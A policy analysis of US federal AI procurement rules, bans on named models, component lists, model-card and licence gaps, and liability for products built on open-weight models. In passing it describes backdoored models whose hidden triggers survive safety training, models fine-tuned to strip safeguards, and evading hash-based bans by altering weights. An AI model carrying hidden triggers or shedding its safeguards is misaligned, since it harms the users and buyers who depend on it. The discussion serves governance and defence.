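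GSA issued the third version in the autumn. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes it as a class deviation, which departs from GSA's regulations and serves as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, may add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to add it to its main standing contracts in a 6 November update, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

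| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Version in force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | An LLM will process government data, unless its role is incidental or it is part of a common commercial product | The government buys a product with an LLM as a material feature, and government data goes in or comes out |
| Foreign models | Complete ban, including components | Duty to maximize use of US-controlled models | Terms on foreign control, with no duty to pass them down for fully open models |
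| Suppliers covered | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Suppliers that handle government data and do AI work |
| Prime contractor's duty | Answer for suppliers' compliance | Due diligence, with flow-downs or attestations | Best efforts at due diligence, with flow-downs, attestations and records |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap, with the percentage left blank | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

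GSA's October clause distinguishes fully open models, whose design, weights, code and datasets are all available for public inspection, from open-weight models, whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not. Contractors need not pass down the foreign-control terms for fully open models or for components that are ordinary open-source software, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models.

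This distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can search published code and data for signs of tampering but can learn much less from weights alone. But few models qualify for the relief, because GSA requires public datasets, which very few developers release.

The clause is mainly a data-protection rule. The government may test a model for safety, but none of the clause's main duties concerns a model's ability to break into networks or help someone make a weapon.

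### Objections from publishers and platforms

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, found complaints from companies at opposite ends of the supply chain. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, objected that flow-down duties could fall on a publisher with no relationship to the government. It argued that such a publisher might never receive government data and could not fulfil the duties, so its models would disappear from government contracts. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) proposed exempting open-weight developers that host nothing.

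Nvidia was right that someone who downloads model weights accepts the publisher's licence and cannot add duties to it without the publisher's agreement. The publisher earns nothing from the government sale, so it has little reason to negotiate. Requiring the publisher to protect the agency's data would also achieve nothing, because the publisher never receives that data and so cannot leak it.

But Nvidia also proposed a general principle, which Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This principle addresses only risks to the data. GSA had also asked for comments on the risk that changes to a model could covertly affect outputs or decisions. Such effects can be introduced during training, before any government data is involved, so Nvidia's principle would place no obligations to the government on the people who trained the model.

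Palantir sells platforms on which customers can run other companies' models. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" to hold a platform to the clause's standards for models it does not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, another contractors' group, said that such companies generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its provider's staff from reviewing what customers submit.

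These objections are strongest for closed models, whose developers can change them at any time and may see the data. A contractor that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids both problems. The contractor still cannot know everything about how the model was trained, but it chose the model and can test it, limit its access to tools and decline to sell it for unsuitable work. Because the contractor can prevent mistakes in selection and configuration at the lowest cost, it is reasonable for GSA to hold it responsible for them.

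BSA (2026), a software industry association, took nearly the opposite position to Nvidia. It wanted the clause to cover model developers and exempt most service providers, which it thought probably could not comply. But it also complained that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers. If GSA had accepted both Nvidia's and BSA's requests, hardly anyone would have had duties for a product built on a downloaded model.

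GSA largely gave Nvidia what it wanted in the October text, deleting the four roles and defining a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract. A publisher that only releases weights does not meet that definition.

Palantir got less, since the prime contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause, but it only has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately. GSA also strengthened its power to suspend models. Under the June draft, it could suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, and now it can suspend one at any time.

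GSA also clarified part of the test for when the clause applies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) had objected that the phrase data "processed by" an LLM was ambiguous. The October clause instead refers to data submitted to or produced by the LLM.

Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that reactions to the new version were mostly favourable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw several terms that could keep technology companies out of government work. GSA had removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still provide related documents on request, and the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier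 Foundation said that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to Will's requests for comment.

### A document tool built on a downloaded model

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) through a GSA contract. Suppose this vendor downloads an open-weight model from an American laboratory, hires a specialist to train it further on public documents, and pays a cloud company to run it. The VA places a $400,000 order.

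The October clause applies because the language model is a material feature of the tool and VA documents go into it. As the prime contractor, the vendor must try to vet the companies it relies on and keep records of doing so. It must also configure the tool with reasonable care for accuracy and give the VA the instructions and technical means to use it in compliance with the clause. The vendor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of learning of a material violation, and it has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or accuracy.

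The cloud company handles VA documents and operates the model, so it is a subcontractor, and the vendor must pass the relevant terms down to it. This duty is less clear if the cloud company only rents out machines and the vendor runs the model itself. The cloud company still handles government data, but the flow-down requirement covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI, and the company could argue that it does none of these.

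The specialist has no duties under the clause because it finished its work without seeing a VA document. Yet its training may have weakened the model's safeguards, and it may have changed the tool's behavior more than anyone else did. The vendor has to find any damage through its own vetting and tests.

The laboratory has no duties either. Under the March draft, it would have been a service provider because it licenses the model, and the vendor would have been responsible for it. Under the June draft, it would have been a developer, and the vendor would have needed it to accept a flow-down clause or sign an attestation. The laboratory would have had little reason to do either for a vendor that pays it nothing. GSA solved this problem by dropping the duty, and did not assign anyone else to check how the laboratory had trained the model.

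If the laboratory later discovers that a certain phrase makes the model reveal other users' documents, the clause does not require it to tell the vendor. Even if the vendor hears of the flaw, the seven-day rule may not apply, because it covers changes to the model and this model has not changed. The vendor could learn of such flaws by monitoring the laboratory's announcements, and an agency could require this in its order.

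If the vendor had chosen Kimi K3, the clause would still impose no obligations on Moonshot, which has no contract and receives no data. But because Kimi K3 is not fully open, the vendor would be subject to the clause's foreign-control terms and have to pass them to the cloud company. This part of the rule applies to the right party, since the vendor decides which model to download.

If the VA terminates the order for cause, the vendor's liability for removing the tool is capped at $100,000, which is 25% of the order's value. If removal costs $150,000, the VA has to pay the other $50,000. The cap makes it easier for small companies to bid, and it probably weakens deterrence only slightly, because losing the order and future government work would usually cost a vendor more.

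### Bans on named and foreign models

Governments also ban particular developers' products from their own systems. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred products from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, from government devices. The federal defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and restricts contractors from using it in their work for the department.

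The Pentagon also keeps a list of what it considers Chinese military companies. An earlier authorization act bars it from contracting with them from 30 June 2026, and from buying their products through other suppliers a year later. DARS's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo on Pentagon purchasing rules, treats Alibaba as a listed company, subject to an exception. But nobody needs a contract with Alibaba to obtain its Qwen models, so the ban may not prevent a contractor from using a free copy.

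A ban on a Chinese chatbot app addresses a different risk from a ban on the weights behind it. The app sends what users type to its operator, but weights running on an American server normally send the developer nothing. The remaining concerns are about the possible effects of training, such as slanted answers, insecure code or hidden behaviour.

Bans on named models also miss models sold under a new name. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so an agency that banned only models sold under Moonshot's name could still buy Composer 2. Extending the ban to derivatives would help only if the agency could find out what each product was built on.

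American developers can face bans too. In early 2026 all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which reportedly insisted on using its model for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

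The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This argument would not apply to downloaded weights, which the developer can no longer change. A government that worries about a supplier's continuing control therefore has a reason to prefer open-weight models, though they offer much less reassurance about what happened in training.

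### Contractors' internal use and private buyers

The October clause ordinarily does not apply when a contractor uses AI only internally. For example, a consulting firm that the VA hires to study waiting times could have Kimi K3 draft the report on the firm's own computers. If the VA never receives or uses the tool, the clause does not cover it unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Baker Botts noted that the March draft did cover AI tools that contractors used internally while performing a contract.

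This exemption means thousands of companies don't have to check every AI feature in their office software. But officials may rely on work from models they know nothing about, and government data may enter those models, though other federal security rules may still protect it. The exemption also reduces GSA's influence over the private market, because a large contractor that had to use approved models for its government work might have found it simplest to use them for everything.

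Government purchasing rules do not apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. Coinbase can make Chinese models the default for its engineers regardless of what GSA decides, unless a separate law restricts the private hosting or use of those models.

Purchasing rules could affect private buyers if suppliers changed their products for everyone to keep government customers. Whether suppliers would do so depends partly on the government's share of AI demand, which can be estimated only roughly from general technology spending. The US federal government spends somewhat more than $100 billion a year on information technology, or about 2% of the more than $5 trillion spent worldwide. If American buyers account for a little over a third of the world total, the federal share of American spending is around 5 or 6%. The federal share of AI spending may be higher or lower, but even if it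 were double, almost nine-tenths of American AI demand would come from other buyers.

Not all federal purchasing goes through the General Services Administration (GSA). Will reported that companies told GSA they might have to pursue government work through other channels.

Open-weight models also make it easy for a supplier to give government customers a different model from the one its other customers get. The VA's vendor could run its tool on an American model for the VA and on Kimi K3 for everyone else. It would have to test both versions, but the rest of the product could stay the same. A closed-model developer that changes its training to satisfy the government is more likely to sell the changed model to all its customers, because training a second one would be expensive.

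## Component lists and supplier attestations: lessons from software security

An agency that wants to keep Kimi out of the products it buys must first find out which products contain it. Buyers of ordinary software have a similar problem, because most programs include components that somebody else wrote, many of them free. From 2021 the US government tried to improve software security through its own purchasing. It used attestations, in which suppliers promised to develop software in certain ways, and software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a program's components.

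### The federal attestation rule

In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into a product from the software company SolarWinds and used it to get into the networks of federal agencies and large companies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define secure development practices and OMB to restrict agencies to software whose producers attest to following them.

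OMB's memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), required agencies to obtain an attestation that a producer followed secure development practices before using its software. The rule covered outside software written, or released in a major new version, after 14 September 2022. A producer that could not attest to a practice could instead describe how it limited the risk and submit a plan to adopt the practice. Agencies could also require an SBOM or an independent assessment, but SBOMs were never mandatory across the government.

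OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (M-23-16, 2023) covers products that contain other people's code. It makes the producer of the finished product responsible for the attestation, as the company "best positioned to ensure its security". Makers of components, whether free or commercial, did not have to sign one. Agencies also needed no attestation for programs they downloaded free of charge, because users of such programs cannot negotiate with the producer. Nvidia made much the same point about model publishers three years later, in objecting to GSA's draft AI clause.

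For the VA's document tool, these rules would have required a signature from the vendor but not from the laboratory that published the model. If VA staff had downloaded the same model themselves, nobody would have signed. The vendor would have made some useful commitments, such as keeping records of where its components came from. But it could not have vouched for the laboratory's training practices, even after NIST published a version of its guidance for AI developers in July 2024.

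The standard form came out in March 2024, almost three years after the executive order. TechTarget's *CISA software supply chain security form omits SBOMs* reported that some experts were unhappy with what CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had left out. Earlier drafts required a chief executive or chief operating officer to sign. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*, the final version also let an employee with authority to bind the company sign. A deliberately false statement on the form could be a crime.

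Nextgov's *Agencies Shouldn’t 'Just Trust' Software Vendors' Security Assurances, IG Warns* (2022) describes an early argument about whether anyone would discover a supplier's false statement. Baker, a federal inspector general, wanted tests to establish that security controls worked, because inspectors had already learned the limits of checking agencies by questionnaire. Steve Lipner of the industry group SAFECode agreed that testing has value but said that good assessments need scarce expertise. He proposed instead auditing a selection of firms and letting the results set an example for the others.

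The Biden administration adopted something like this in its last week. In Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025), it acknowledged that some suppliers had committed to security practices and then left well-known, exploitable flaws in their products. CISA would have collected evidence along with the attestations and checked a sample. The government would have published the results by company name, and officials could have referred failures to the Attorney General. President Trump cancelled the plan in June 2025, before it had started. Three changes to federal purchasing regulations that would have strengthened the original scheme were also still pending, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*.

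On 23 January 2026, OMB memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, rescinded both earlier memoranda. OMB called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also thought the policy had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks and had ignored insecure hardware.

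Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, and now of their hardware too. They may keep using the attestation form and may write contracts that entitle them to an SBOM on request. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) explains that a cloud provider subject to such a term must list what is in the live service, not a test version. The same condition would be useful for AI services, because their operators can change the model without changing the product name.

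### Evidence on compliance and cost

The best public evidence on compliance comes from the largest buyer, the Department of Defense. Agencies were supposed to have attestations for critical software by June 2024 and for everything else by September. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD’s FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025) found that in October 2024 the department did not have a complete inventory of the software that needed attestations. It held some attestations, though the published version redacts the number, and had no estimated date for getting the rest. Part of the failure was therefore the buyer's, since a department cannot chase suppliers for attestations if it does not know what software it runs.

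A survey of suppliers is weaker evidence. Federal Times' *Many software makers will miss Biden's cybersecurity deadline today* (2024) reported on the day of the June deadline that 84% of respondents had not adopted SBOMs and that 65% said their companies were unaware of the executive order. Lineaje, which sells tools for managing this problem, surveyed just over 100 security professionals. The 84% also does not measure breaches of the attestation rule, since a company could attest without producing an SBOM. The lack of awareness three years after the order is more significant. In 2024 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, was still recommending that the Department of Homeland Security define critical software further, although critical software had the earliest deadline.

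*CISA Seeks Comments on New Security Attestation for Software Procurements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives CISA's estimate of the paperwork for suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security. CISA expected 2,689 first-time forms a year and half as many resubmissions after major software changes, or about 4,000 forms a year. The estimate did not include other agencies' suppliers, though one form could serve several agencies.

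There were many forms, but each may have taken little work. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, wrote after the repeal that SAFECode's members had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". A company with a mature security programme already followed the practices and only had to say so. Lipner expects the new arrangement to be more work if each agency writes its own questions. SAFECode's members are presumably better prepared than most suppliers, so the form may have been harder for small firms, but Lipner's point about separate questions applies even more strongly to them.

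OMB's memo contains no figures on cost or security. Its word "unproven" is fair, because none of this evidence compares the security of suppliers that attested with that of suppliers that did not. Its word "burdensome" is much more doubtful, because the duty applied in full for only sixteen months and the central checks that might have enforced it never began.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union also puts the duty on the company that sells the finished product, but requires far more of that company. The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to other devices or networks. It applies to sellers whoever their customers are, whereas the American rule applied only to those who wanted to sell to the federal government.

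A manufacturer that builds a free component into its product must exercise due diligence so that the component does not compromise the product's security. It must list at least the product's top-level components in a software bill of materials (SBOM). If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must fix the problem in its own product, tell the component's maintainer, and share any code it wrote for the fix. Breaches of the main requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

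The Act has a separate category for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, typically foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report some serious problems, but it cannot be fined. Volunteers who only contribute code to somebody else's project have no duties.

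Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties cover products already on the market. Most of the other requirements, including due diligence and the SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

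Suppose a German company sells hospitals a program with a Qwen model inside it. The company is the manufacturer, and the free model does not excuse it from securing the product. The Act's preamble suggests four ways to check a component:

- look for the CE mark, which shows that the component's own manufacturer has declared that it meets the rules;
- look at its history of security updates;
- search the European vulnerability database for known flaws;
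- run further security tests.

The first three work poorly for a downloaded model. Model files do not normally carry a CE mark. Developers tend to publish a new model instead of repairing the old one, so a lack of updates does not necessarily mean that a model is neglected or that it is safe. Vulnerability databases suit flaws that exist in one version of a program and disappear in the next, but a model's tendency to occasionally write insecure code is a matter of degree and may persist in models derived from it. The remaining option is testing, which costs the most, and the German company has to do it without seeing the training data.

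A programmer who finds a flaw in free software can read the code, correct the faulty lines and send the correction back. Nobody can yet edit model weights that precisely. The German company would probably filter the model's inputs, remove some of its permissions or switch to another model, and none of these would give Alibaba a correction to pass on to other users.

The Act's requirements for the model's developer are less clear. The Act defines software as computer code, and lawyers can argue about whether model weights, which are numbers, qualify when a company publishes them alone. Moonshot would have trouble claiming the steward's light treatment for Kimi K3 in any case, because it is a business publishing its own product. Its licence also requires large hosts to negotiate separate terms, which free-software licences do not do. Regulators would then have to decide whether Moonshot is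 a manufacturer and enforce that decision in Beijing. The EU AI Act has its own rules for developers of such models.

The Cyber Resilience Act also covers only the security of the product itself. Under the Act, the manufacturer is answerable if the Qwen model lets an intruder reach patients' files, but has no duty to find out whether the model could help somebody attack a different hospital.

### What a bill of materials for AI would record

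A software bill of materials (SBOM) is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a component. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging component. Companies around the world had to work out which of their programs contained it, and those with good SBOMs could search them for Log4j.

Two standard SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. SPDX can record a model's type, training information, known limitations and safety risk level, and can link the model to the datasets used for training and testing. CycloneDX can also record a component's ancestors and descendants. For the VA vendor's tool, a full list might look like this:

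| Entry | What the vendor would record | How the VA could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version, developer and file hash | Compare the hash with the developer's |
| Later changes | Who trained it further, on which data, and the new hash | Ask the specialist for training records |
| Original training data | Names and sources of the datasets | Usually impossible, because the developer has not published them |
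| Models that supplied training text | Names and versions | Usually impossible |
| Surrounding software | The program that runs the model, its filters and tools | Scan the product |
| Terms | The licence and any use policy | Read the originals |
| Tests | Methods, results and dates | Repeat the tests |

A buyer can check the hash more reliably than any other entry. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same output. If the vendor's hash matches the one on the laboratory's website, the vendor has an exact copy of the laboratory's file.

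A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. A model that inserts a hidden flaw into every thousandth program it writes still has a valid hash. A match helps only if somebody has tested that exact file and published the results along with its hash.

The match also disappears if even one of Kimi K3's parameters changes, because about half the bits of the hash then change. People routinely round a model's weights to save memory and run it on cheaper machines, which produces a new hash but often leaves the model's behaviour almost the same. Brief training that removes the model's refusals also produces a new hash. A buyer who sees only the hashes cannot tell the harmless change from the dangerous one.

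A list of approved hashes works much better than a list of banned ones, because any change to a model's weights changes its hash. If an agency bans the hash of Kimi K3, anyone can evade the ban by rounding the weights. If the agency permits only the hashes of models it has tested, a rounded copy of an approved model fails to match, and the vendor has to explain what changed. The drawback is that legitimate modifications also need fresh approval, and the ability to modify a model is much of the reason for using open weights.

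Anyone who modifies a model could preserve its chain of provenance by signing a record of the hash they started with, the changes they made and the hash they ended with. Buyers would have to trust the signer's account of the changes. They could check that account to some extent, since a lightly retrained model's weights usually stay close to those of its parent, and anyone with both files can compare them. But a customer who uses a model over the internet has no file to hash or compare.

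Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, or let the older model grade the new one's answers. This kind of ancestry leaves no trace in the weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this a hidden heritage problem in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. A company that builds on the new model cannot tell whether the model's way of refusing requests, or its slant on a political question, came from a system the company has never heard of.

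### What model cards and licences pass on

Today most of this information, if disclosed at all, appears in the model card that accompanies a model on Hugging Face. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models with the most downloads there on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card of some kind, and 376 had fields on safety. But the safety text was often a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no description of how the model was tested or when its safeguards fail. Developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had shaped theirs.

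Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words a model card contained, while developers' habits explained far more. Word counts are a crude measure of documentation, since a developer can use the right words and disclose nothing. Still, if buyers were rewarding good cards, we would expect some relationship between downloads and word counts. These results are evidence that the market will not produce usable component records unless large buyers insist on them.

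Only 106 of the 500 cards referred to a use policy, which sets out what people may not do with a model, while 425 gave a licence. Chae and colleagues also doubt that many of the policies are enforceable, because American judges have been reluctant to uphold terms that a user could reach only through a link and never accepted. Some developers also undermine their own policies. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Most Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use and modify the work for any purpose, so a user who has read only the licence has good reason to think that no use is prohibited.

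Chae and colleagues want model cards to disclose which earlier models a model was built from. They also want licences that are written for open-weight models and include the use policy. A licence may still be legally weak, because it rests on copyright, which requires a human author, and it is unsettled whether weights qualify.

Developers often drop a model's licence restrictions when they build it into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face into 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the application under permissive terms. This does not cancel any rights the model's developer had, but a company that relies on the new licence will see no ban on, for example, military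 use, and may build something the original licence prohibits.

Licence restrictions can disappear when one model is built from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compares the licences of parent and child models on Hugging Face. Google's licence for its Gemma models prohibits certain uses, but when a descendant of Gemma carries a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such prohibitions. The paper attributes this change to a preference for openness that outweighs the fear of being sued.

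These findings come from public projects, whose licences anyone can read. Commercial products may have fewer licence conflicts, because companies have lawyers and something to lose, but outsiders cannot check. A software prototype by Jewitt and colleagues, with rules for almost 200 licence clauses, could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications. Nobody yet has a reason to run such a tool, but a large buyer could give suppliers one by refusing products with unresolved conflicts.

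### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor's Composer 2 shows how easily the origins of a commercial AI product can go undisclosed. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced the model. Within days, a user found an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in the product's data traffic, and Cursor confirmed the connection. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, called the omission a mistake. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, was content and said that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks.

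So Cursor stole nothing and apparently did not breach the licence. That does little to help a customer with a policy against Chinese models. The customer could not inspect the weights, which stayed with Cursor and its hosts, and the use of Kimi was discovered because of a label that Cursor could easily have removed. An SBOM requirement would have obliged Cursor to name Kimi at the start. It would have worked here because Cursor knew which model it had used and had no strong reason to lie.

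Later modifiers may not know a model's full history. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution across several countries. Anyone involved can introduce a harmful behaviour, and each round makes it harder to establish who did. Casper and colleagues also report that developers have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. If someone uploads one of these under a new name and omits the parent model from the model card, an honest vendor that builds on it will pass on a false record.

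### Section 889 and relabelled equipment

The United States has already tried to enforce a strict rule on the origin of components. Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 names five Chinese companies: the telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2019, the law has barred federal agencies from buying these companies' covered equipment. Since August 2020, it has also barred agencies from contracting with any company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if that system is not used for government work.

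That second rule goes much further into private business than the GSA clause does, but contractors need only make a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying that they comply. They must check the information they already hold about who made their equipment, and the regulation expressly does not require an audit. Hikvision and Dahua have long made cameras that other companies sell under their own brands. A contractor whose records show only that it bought such a camera from an American distributor can therefore make its inquiry, find nothing and certify that it complies.

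Federal agencies have made the mistake too. In December 2021 TechCrunch and the trade publication IPVM reported, based on purchasing records, that at least three had bought cameras from Lorex, which Dahua owned at the time. Some sellers lie. In November 2019 federal prosecutors charged Aventura, a New York company, with selling Chinese-made surveillance equipment to the US military and others as American-made.

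Section 889 covers equipment produced by the five companies even when it is sold under another name, but relabelling makes that equipment hard to find. Investigators can open a suspect camera and examine its chips and internal software. If a supplier offers a model only over the internet, they can do little more than send it prompts and look for stray identifiers, and the supplier can replace the model overnight.

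It is also harder to decide whether a model counts as Chinese than whether a camera does, because a camera comes from a particular factory. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2. A law covering only models that received more than half their training from a Chinese developer would exclude Composer 2, and other companies could avoid the law by training for longer. Yet hidden behaviour in the base might survive the extra training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted such behaviour in test models, and it persisted through the safety training they then applied. A law covering every model with any Chinese ancestor would not need a threshold, but it would cover a great many harmless products and depend entirely on ancestry records that are often missing.

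An agency can still get useful information from a signed attestation if it asks a narrow question. A vendor usually cannot say whether a model is safe, but it does know which file it downloaded and whom it paid to modify it, and it can answer at almost no cost. A company that knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer to win federal money risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. The agency could also require the vendor to ask each of its suppliers the same question. The answers will be reliable as far back as the last company that could lose a contract over a false one. Beyond that company, the vendor is relying on a model card.

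## Liability for building on or running a free model

An injured person can learn from a component list whom to sue, but not whether the claim would succeed. Suppose the hospital program that the German company built on Qwen misreads a chart, and a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. The patient might sue the hospital that deployed the program, the company that built it, or Alibaba, which trained the model and gave it away. The two main kinds of claim are negligence and product liability.

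### What an injured person must prove

In a negligence case, the patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable party would have, and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates. American judges sometimes test for carelessness with a formula from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. If a precaution costs B and would prevent a loss of L that has probability P, skipping it is careless when B is less than P × L. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs a hospital $10,000 a year and would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million injury. P × L is $20,000, which is more than the check costs, so skipping it would be careless.

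A court can examine a hospital's procedures and compare them with those of other hospitals. A negligence claim against Alibaba would be much harder to prove, because the patient would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently in training and that the model would then have read the chart correctly.

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the defendant's conduct. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect affects every unit, and in many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The third kind is an inadequate warning. Copies of a model's weights are normally identical, so claims about models will mostly concern design and warnings, where the arguments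 are similar to those in a negligence case.

These rules apply to companies that sell or distribute products. A hospital that only uses a program would usually face a negligence claim instead. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

### The component-parts doctrine

Under the American component-parts doctrine, as the American Law Institute stated it in 1998, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the company that chose the part and built it into the product is responsible.

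A company called Vitek made jaw implants partly from DuPont's Teflon, which wore down and broke into fragments inside the joint. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont, because Teflon was not defective in itself and DuPont had not designed the implant. Many patients therefore had a good claim only against Vitek, which had no money to pay them.

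Alibaba's position resembles DuPont's, since Qwen is a general-purpose model with many harmless uses and Alibaba had no part in designing the hospital program. If Qwen misreads one chart in a thousand and the German company let it set doses without review, the fault lies in the company's design. The comparison is weaker for hidden faults. If training left Qwen with a concealed trigger that made it falsify doses, the model itself would be defective, and an integrator might have no practical way to detect the trigger.

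A federal judge in Florida has applied the doctrine to a chatbot. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app could count as a product where the alleged defects were in its design and not in the ideas it expressed. She also allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The judge decided only whether the allegations could support a claim. No jury decided the point, because both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and other suits over harm to minors, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. A developer that publishes weights and never speaks to the integrator would be much harder to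 hold liable on that theory.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by their defective products, even if the manufacturers took every reasonable precaution. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

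Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and the preamble names AI systems as an example. Information and bare source code are not products. Lawyers may argue over whether published weights are software or information, as they may under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the hospital program is clearly software.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside the course of a commercial activity. A university group that uploads a model for anyone to use would normally be exempt, but Alibaba might not be, because supplying a model free of charge can still be a commercial activity. The preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Most open-weight releases do not fully meet that description, and European courts have yet to decide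 how much this matters.

The patient does not need to win that argument, because a manufacturer that builds a free component into its product is liable for the component's defects. If Alibaba's release was non-commercial, only the German company is liable. If it was commercial, both can be liable, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. Alibaba could then defend itself by proving that the hospital program's design was at fault. This defense resembles the American doctrine, except that the burden of proof is on the component's maker.

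A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. A mechanic who replaces a car's brakes can use this defence if the airbag later fails. The defence would seldom help a company that retrains a model, because further training can change behaviour the company never meant to alter.

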